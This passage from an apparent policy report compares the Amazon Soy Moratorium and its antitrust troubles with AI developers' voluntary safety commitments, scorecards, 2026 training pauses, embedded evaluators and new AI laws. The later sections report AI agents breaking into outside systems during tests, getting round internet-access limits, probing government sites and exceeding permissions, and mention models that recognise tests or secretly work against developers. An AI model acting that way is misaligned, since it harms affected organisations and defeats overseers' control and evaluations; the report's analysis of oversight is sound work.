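The full model, which also controls for differences between places, gives a reduction of 0.66 points, plus or minus 0.32. That is a 35% reduction (plus or minus 16 points), or 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved between 2006 and 2016. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres, so the moratorium very probably saved forest, but the amount is uncertain by a factor of three.

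Much of the forest saved was outside soy farms, and land prices may explain why. In a hypothetical case, clearing a hectare costs $1,000, and the cleared land is worth $800 as pasture but $2,000 if a soy farmer might buy it later. Clearing earns $1,000 if soy from that land can be sold and loses $200 if it cannot. The moratorium would then discourage even a rancher who had never grown soy from clearing forest. The fixed cut-off date mattered because land cleared after it stayed ineligible however long the owner waited.

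This evidence is stronger than most of the evidence on Responsible Care or ski resorts. Although traders chose to join the moratorium, the study compares areas of land, and an area's location determined whether it was covered. The boundary followed the natural edge of the Amazon forest, which cuts across states and municipalities, so land on both sides often had the same local government. Before 2006, deforestation trends were similar in the regions compared.

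### Clearing elsewhere and government enforcement

A ban in one region can push clearing into another, which reduces the environmental benefit. If clearing moved from the Amazon into the comparison area, the estimate of the moratorium's effect would also be too large. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for displacement near the border between the two regions, where they expected it to be strongest, and found no relative increase in clearing on soy land. They could not rule out displacement to more distant places. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges later evidence that some of the pressure to clear land may have moved to regions such as the Cerrado.

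Heilmayr and colleagues also tested whether the moratorium led farmers to clear forest for uses other than soy. They repeated the analysis using only land that had not become soy fields by 2017 and found no significant increase in clearing in the Amazon. Soy farms there did not clear significantly more land for other purposes either.

Government enforcement is the more serious rival explanation, because the government launched a major campaign against deforestation in 2004. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, and the decline began before the moratorium. Heilmayr and colleagues credit the moratorium with only a quarter of the decline on soy land. The effect remained when they checked whether closer government monitoring, limits on credit for farmers who broke forest rules, or a blacklist of heavily deforested municipalities could explain it.

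The moratorium also depended on the government's satellites and property register. Where the working group did not monitor and farms were not on the register, the estimated reduction in deforestation was 0.16 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Where both were in place, it was 1.53 points. Registration without the moratorium had no measurable effect. Some of the gap between the two estimates may come from location, since the group monitored the municipalities with the most soy, which probably had the most soy-related clearing to prevent. But a ban seems unlikely to deter farmers who know that nobody is checking.

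The moratorium could not protect the forest by itself. By 2019 the yearly loss of Amazon forest had doubled from its 2012 low, although the traders were still refusing soy from newly cleared land.

### The cartel accusation

Soy growers objected that private companies were forbidding what Brazilian law allowed. In 2019 members of President Jair Bolsonaro's government also criticised the moratorium as undemocratic. Growers in Mato Grosso, the national farmers' confederation and committees of Congress later complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the moratorium was a collective boycott by buyers.

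In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against the two trade associations and about 30 companies, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an article by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse. The investigators also ordered the companies to suspend the moratorium immediately or pay a fine of 250,000 reais a day. A federal court blocked that order within days. Wikipedia's article *Amazon Soy Moratorium* reports that in late September CADE set a new date for the suspension, 1 January 2026. Before that date, Flávio Dino, a Supreme Court judge, froze every case about the moratorium, including CADE's.

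The growers' case was plausible, because if buyers of 90% of a crop agree on whose crop to refuse, they could use the same arrangement to push down prices. Rausch and colleagues compared the prices that farmers received in areas covered by the moratorium with those in nearby areas outside it. They found no systematic difference, which they treat as evidence that the traders did not fix prices. The comparison is a reasonable test, although some of the team work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which belonged to the working group and supported the moratorium in court. But it covers only soy that farmers managed to sell, so it would miss the loss to a farmer whom the traders refused.

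They also found that farmers had little to gain from ending the moratorium. Soy growers already had enough eligible land on their own farms to expand the Amazon's soy area by nearly 20%. Amazon soy production grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School, an environmental school at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

CADE never decided whether the moratorium broke competition law. American courts have dealt with similar cases. Pitofsky (1998) reviewed them in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce US antitrust law. He thought the law rarely prevents genuine self-regulation, and that courts usually weigh a code's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically.

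An association runs almost no legal risk if it publishes guidelines that members do not agree to follow. It can usually name firms that fall short too, because customers then decide for themselves whether to buy. Enforcement by the association attracts closer scrutiny, and Pitofsky emphasised three considerations:

- **Effect on the market.** In the *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* case, a buying cooperative had expelled a stationery seller. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as automatically illegal without some evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed.
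- **Fair procedure.** Makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that holds wires inside buildings, sent 230 people to an association's annual meeting to vote against a rival's plastic version. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later ruled on the dispute in *Allied Tube*. Pitofsky cited it as an example of self-regulation that the law should not tolerate.
- **Members' own interests.** Television broadcasters had a rule against advertising more than one product in a 30-second commercial. A court struck it down because it increased demand for the airtime that the broadcasters sold.

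The moratorium does well on the last two. Satellite images and a fixed date leave little room for bias, and the traders do not seem to have profited from paying less for soy. The difficulty is its effect on the market, because a farmer whom the soy traders refused lost most of the possible buyers, whereas a firm expelled by the chemical distributors' association could go on trading.

The closest American precedent is *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941). Makers of designer dresses had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal even though its purpose was to stop copying. Pitofsky thought the case would probably be decided the same way today, but he doubted that the court's broad warning against private enforcement should still carry as much weight.

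Breaking the law would not necessarily have justified a joint refusal to buy from the farmers either. In a case involving dentists in Indiana, the court held that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is unlawful. Such collusion is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Brazilian agencies took part in the moratorium's working group, but that may not amount to active supervision, and the moratorium also covered legal clearing.

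A code's members therefore face a conflict between making a penalty effective and keeping it lawful. The traders' threat not to buy was credible because they held 90% of the market, but that share also made the threat look like a boycott. The Accord's buying ban involves the same conflict, as would an agreement by AI developers to refuse to deal with a company that broke a shared safety rule.

### The tax laws and the traders' exit

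A tax law ended the moratorium. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax incentives and public land to companies that took part in such agreements, according to the agricultural consultancy Datagro. Rondônia, another Amazon state, passed a similar one. The Supreme Court initially suspended the Mato Grosso law, but Dino later reversed part of that decision. In a written vote, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, Toffoli, another of the court's judges, quotes Dino's reasoning that a private agreement does not bind the state when it decides how to award tax incentives.

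The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Four days later the soy processors' association, ABIOVE, announced it was leaving the moratorium, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). The decision affected companies including Bunge, Cargill and the Brazilian trader Amaggi. A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than its competitors, so each departure made it harder for the others to stay.

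On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional, but it also upheld the state laws, so states may withdraw tax breaks from companies that make such agreements. It ordered the courts and CADE to end all cases claiming that the moratorium was illegal. CADE dismissed its case in September without ruling on the merits and closed it for good on 7 October. CADE also fined the Mato Grosso growers' association 250,000 reais for trying to delay the outcome, but a federal court suspended the fine a week later.

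Rausch and colleagues estimate that ending the moratorium will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The projection relies on the moratorium's effect in its first decade, when government policy and the soy market were different. The Amazon Environmental Research Institute, a Brazilian non-profit, forecast up to 30% more Amazon deforestation by 2045. An Environment Ministry official disputed that forecast in Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*, questioning whether it accounted for companies' own commitments and foreign laws against products linked to deforestation. He expected deforestation to keep falling, though more slowly, if the government kept up enforcement.

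Most of the companies that left still say they will reduce deforestation in their supply chains. If each sets its own rules, farmers may sell soy from old fields to strict buyers and soy from newly cleared land to everyone else. The European Union has passed a law against imports linked to deforestation but delayed applying it, and it buys only about 15% of Brazil's soy, according to Superinteressante's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (2026).

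In June 2026 the US trade representative's office cited the Mato Grosso law in its case for a 25% tariff on Brazil, arguing that such laws removed private companies' reasons to curb deforestation and gave the country an unfair advantage.

Among other replacements, Rausch and colleagues propose a public list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, which a 2023 decree already allows the Environment Ministry to publish. The list might reduce the competition problem, because each trader could consult it and decide separately whether to buy. But separate decisions would also make it weaker than the moratorium unless most traders made the same choice. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, reports that ABIOVE welcomed the August ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. The Mato Grosso growers' association promised to fight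 any future agreement that brought back the moratorium's restrictions.

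## AI developers' promises since 2023 and how far they were kept

Few of the promises AI developers have made since 2023 are as easy to verify as the one Brazil's soy traders made, which could be checked by satellite. The developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train large models that can write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Their promises mostly concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

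Governments asked for the first two sets of promises, in 2023 and 2024, which makes them more like the EPA's 33/50 Program than like Responsible Care. The frontier safety frameworks that followed are each company's own policy.

### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, officials admitted that some companies already did some of what they were promising, but argued that the commitments would raise standards overall.

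The table summarises each promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and includes a judgement of whether an outsider could tell if a company had broken it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Promise | Could an outsider spot a breach? |
|---|---|
| Test major new models for dangers, using outside experts as well as staff | Partly; a missing test is easier to spot than a careless one |
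| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Barely; joining a forum goes most of the way |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Barely, because companies keep their security arrangements secret |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes, if there is no reward, but the company decides which flaws count |
| Help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images | Partly; there is no deadline |
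| Publish a report on each major new model | Yes |
| Prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias | No |
| Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

The promise to publish reports is the clearest. Each report should cover the model's safety tests, limitations and effects on fairness, so a company that releases a major model without one has broken its word. But the July text applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that frontier moves as new models appear, a company that always trails the leader slightly never has to publish a report. The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. That fixed the problem for companies behind the leaders, but still left out the smaller,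 cheaper models that a company may sell alongside its best one.

The promise about recognising AI-generated content has a similar gap. It covers systems introduced after a company has developed a way to mark their output, so a company that hasn't finished its marking system hasn't yet broken it. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

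A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded people who reported flaws, but their rewards excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. That may not break the promise to test, which sets no minimum length or standard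 for testing.

### What the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taken word for word from the text, and gave each of the 16 companies one point for every indicator that its own publications showed it had met. They counted material available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

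OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53.3% in the published paper's results, 54% in its abstract, and 52.3% in an earlier draft by Wang and colleagues.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The published paper also gives this average as 22.9% in its results, but that cannot be right. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 possible points, so an average of 22.9% would require 11 points. The other five companies earned at most two points each, for a maximum of ten. The draft's figure of 16.7% equals eight points, which is within that maximum.

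Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. That commitment accounts for four indicators, so a company that had done nothing could gain 13 percentage points from it. Vague wording also made the scoring generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

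The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A low score is direct evidence of a broken promise on that commitment, but much weaker evidence on weight security, since a company may reasonably avoid describing its defences to potential attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the security indicators publicly, so the others could probably disclose more.

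The study also has no comparison group, and it did not score companies before they signed. A company that had met 25 indicators for years would get the same 83% as one that met them only because it had promised to. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the gap would reflect selection bias rather than an effect of signing. A better test would also score each company's publications from the year before it signed and compare the change with that of developers that never signed, such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but nobody seems to have done this.

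### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, and the others included xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counts four later signatories in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

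Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If a company could not keep risks below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies).

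That is the strongest promise in either set. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and a high or vague threshold will rarely force it to stop. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. The deadline was the easiest part for outsiders to check.

By the deadline of 10 February 2025, ten of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded each company's policy. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades are one organisation's judgement. The ten companies were not all equally late; Meta, for example, had published a framework.

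Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories had frameworks when METR counted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six of the eight that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

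The Seoul promise probably changed what some companies published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the promise did not prompt those. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the two weeks before the deadline, and it is hard to see why they would otherwise have done so at the same time. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had still published no framework by June 2026, but this is weak evidence of the promise's effect because they are only two companies and work under different laws.

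### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that matched the best company score on each criterion would have scored 54%.

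Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on how the company would decide whether to continue with a model, but every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept. Without a risk tolerance, a company can follow its procedure exactly and still approve almost any model. OpenAI, for example, has an advisory group that reviews the evidence about a model's dangers, but the company's leaders can decide without the group's participation.

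Some promises in the frameworks are specific enough that a breach would be clear. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised an outside audit every year. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures.

xAI promised to share its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Its draft framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. The final version, published in August 2025, did not, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above the thresholds in the draft. Without the draft, outsiders would have found it harder to see what had changed. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had weakened over time, and that companies often gave no record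 of the changes or reasons for them.

The 18% median needs careful interpretation because the criteria describe an ideal that industries such as aviation took decades to approach, and a framework may understate or overstate what a company does in practice. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, but AI Lab Watch, which counted other kinds of safety work, gave them 20% and 5%.

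### The companies rewrite their pledges to pause

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Until 3 June, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from published documents and a survey, which it sorted under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

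According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI systems that could threaten humanity, was a D+.

An institute that campaigns on advanced AI chose the panel that gave these grades, and most of the panelists are worried about the technology. Individual experts' grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey and may have lost points for information that others supplied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies for publishing their model weights, although doing so lets customers add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable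 complaint about the index's weighting, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding depends less on the experts' opinions than the index's other findings do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

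Anthropic's change drew the most attention. In 2023 it published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and presented it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company instead promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

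Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Clothing brands faced a similar difficulty, so the Bangladesh Accord required its members to leave a dangerous factory together. A developer that stops alone also loses customers and researchers to its rivals.

But the risk of losing ground to competitors also existed in 2023, and the pledge had earned Anthropic trust partly because it might prove expensive. The new condition also does little to restrain the industry as a whole. If every developer promised to pause only when it was well ahead, at most one would have to pause at a time. In a close race none would, even though competition would then be putting the most pressure on safety. Each company would also judge for itself whether its lead was big enough.

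Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release new systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. That goes too far for Anthropic, since a company can drop a promise to stop without planning to release a dangerous model. It is harder to decide whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. The text lets companies change how they meet the commitments but requires them to publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. However, refusing to develop a model with intolerable risks is arguably a commitment itself, rather than a way of meeting one.

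### The pauses of 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence just before events tested these policies. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and both companies then stopped some of their work.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by rewarding success at tasks, that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

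On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) got round limits on its internet access during a training run on the 20th. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (AP, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

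Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

These decisions are stronger evidence of restraint than a published policy, because a delay gives rivals time to catch up and an unreleased model earns no revenue. But outsiders cannot tell how much a firm gave up, or independently confirm what it stopped and for how long. The August pause was also brief. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

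### Why the companies stopped

The incidents are the most convincing explanation. The companies mostly stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, such as hacking tests, the riskier forms of training and giving models access to tools. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen something less disruptive, or made a general promise to be careful. They also had a direct interest in preventing another break-in, which could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Responsible Care's members seem to have done better on accidents than on emissions for a similar reason.

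Commercial interest may also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and they are unlikely to want one that goes beyond its instructions. Even without a safety framework, a careful company might have held back such a model as a defective product.

The companies' earlier promises explain less of why they paused. In February Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, yet it stopped some of its work six months later, which would have been less likely if such pledges were the main reason for pausing. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic paused particular activities for a few weeks, whereas the old pledge covered whole models and could have led to a much longer pause. OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which suggests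 the existing rules had not dealt well with what happened.

OpenAI's framework seems to have affected how it released Astra. The company had defined a critical level of hacking ability in advance, and on 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. OpenAI might have imposed the same limits without the framework, but staff who wanted them would have had no published standard to cite, and outsiders would have had less reason to expect them.

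The effect of public pressure is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the incidents caused much of the pressure. Timing may help distinguish them, since a company that fears another incident should act when it discovers the first, while one that fears bad publicity may wait until the public finds out. Reports on OpenAI's September pause support both explanations. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to the training run on 20 September, but AP linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before news of the pause.

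By then, criticism was also coming from inside the industry. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Their statements came too late to explain the August pauses, but they may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop again without appearing weak.

No American law appears to have required the pauses, although companies may have hoped to avoid stricter laws. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September came too late to have caused the pauses, unless the companies were already acting with it in mind.

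A company that delayed a dangerous model at its own expense, before anything had gone wrong, would offer a clearer test of the promises. Meta may have done this. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. OpenAI also decided on 7 August to pause some work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, but this was less than a month after the July break-in.

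## Who checks AI developers and what a breach costs, compared with the older codes

On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let others check their safety controls. No outsider had been able to confirm the two companies' pauses. Their executives joined President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.

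### The accord and its deadlines

The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should make sure the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

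The accord is not legally binding. The National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord doesn't name any auditors, define who is qualified to be one, specify how they should test a model or require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't tell the directors what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The chemical distributors' association expelled members that refused an audit, but the accord has no such rule for a company that never hires an auditor.

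Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One evaluator might look only at a narrow set of controls that it had helped to design. The gap she describes is real, although her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies build their own models, and both had joined the commitments of 2023 and 2024. If the accord reassures the public, they will benefit without having promised to admit an auditor.

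*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force started work that month with a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

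The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House then announced. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

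These dates make a broken promise easier to spot, as the Seoul deadline did in 2025. But the auditors are due a month before the standards. The White House calls the standards "internal", which suggests each company may write its own. Like Responsible Care's certifiers, an auditor would then check only whether a company was pursuing its own goals.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while only its developer uses it, and the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so their test behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do afterwards. Apollo is an evaluator that wants more access,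 but the Hugging Face break-in supports its case. The agents escaped during OpenAI's own testing, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and sees how it trains and monitors its models. Anthropic promised such evaluators in September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise.

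Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an AI evaluator, began on 15 October with six people. They received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models.

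METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can make it remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them.

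Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI developers for its evaluations. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, fits this standard less well because it sells services built on Anthropic's models.

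OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
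- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment in the later stages of training.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training and help to debug them.

Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

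Critics compared this with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

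The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may be reasonable for a first attempt to start small, but assessors most need to hear from staff who know of a problem that managers have missed, and employees may hesitate to speak if they know their employer will find out.

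Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The access may be similar, but bank examiners work for an authority that can order changes, and the bank can't send them away. METR and Apollo work inside these companies by invitation, and neither evaluator can stop a release. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to avoid offending a company that controls its access. Developers still choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors before the experiment, and neither developer has announced that a second body will recheck the results.

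The publication terms are still stronger than those of most older codes. METR's findings about Anthropic will be public, unlike INPO's reports on nuclear plants, but no reader will have a duty to act on them.

### Promises with a law behind them

Several laws now require developers to do things that they had previously only promised.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Starts | Maximum fine |
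|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | August 2025; the Commission could fine from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

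SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and can be fined for not following it, so breaking its own published policy can now be illegal. A developer can still change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is material. It must report incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury.

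A drawback of enforcing a company's own policy is that a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. SaferAI had already found in its scoring that several frameworks weakened over time. The law sets the topics a framework must cover, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore not count.

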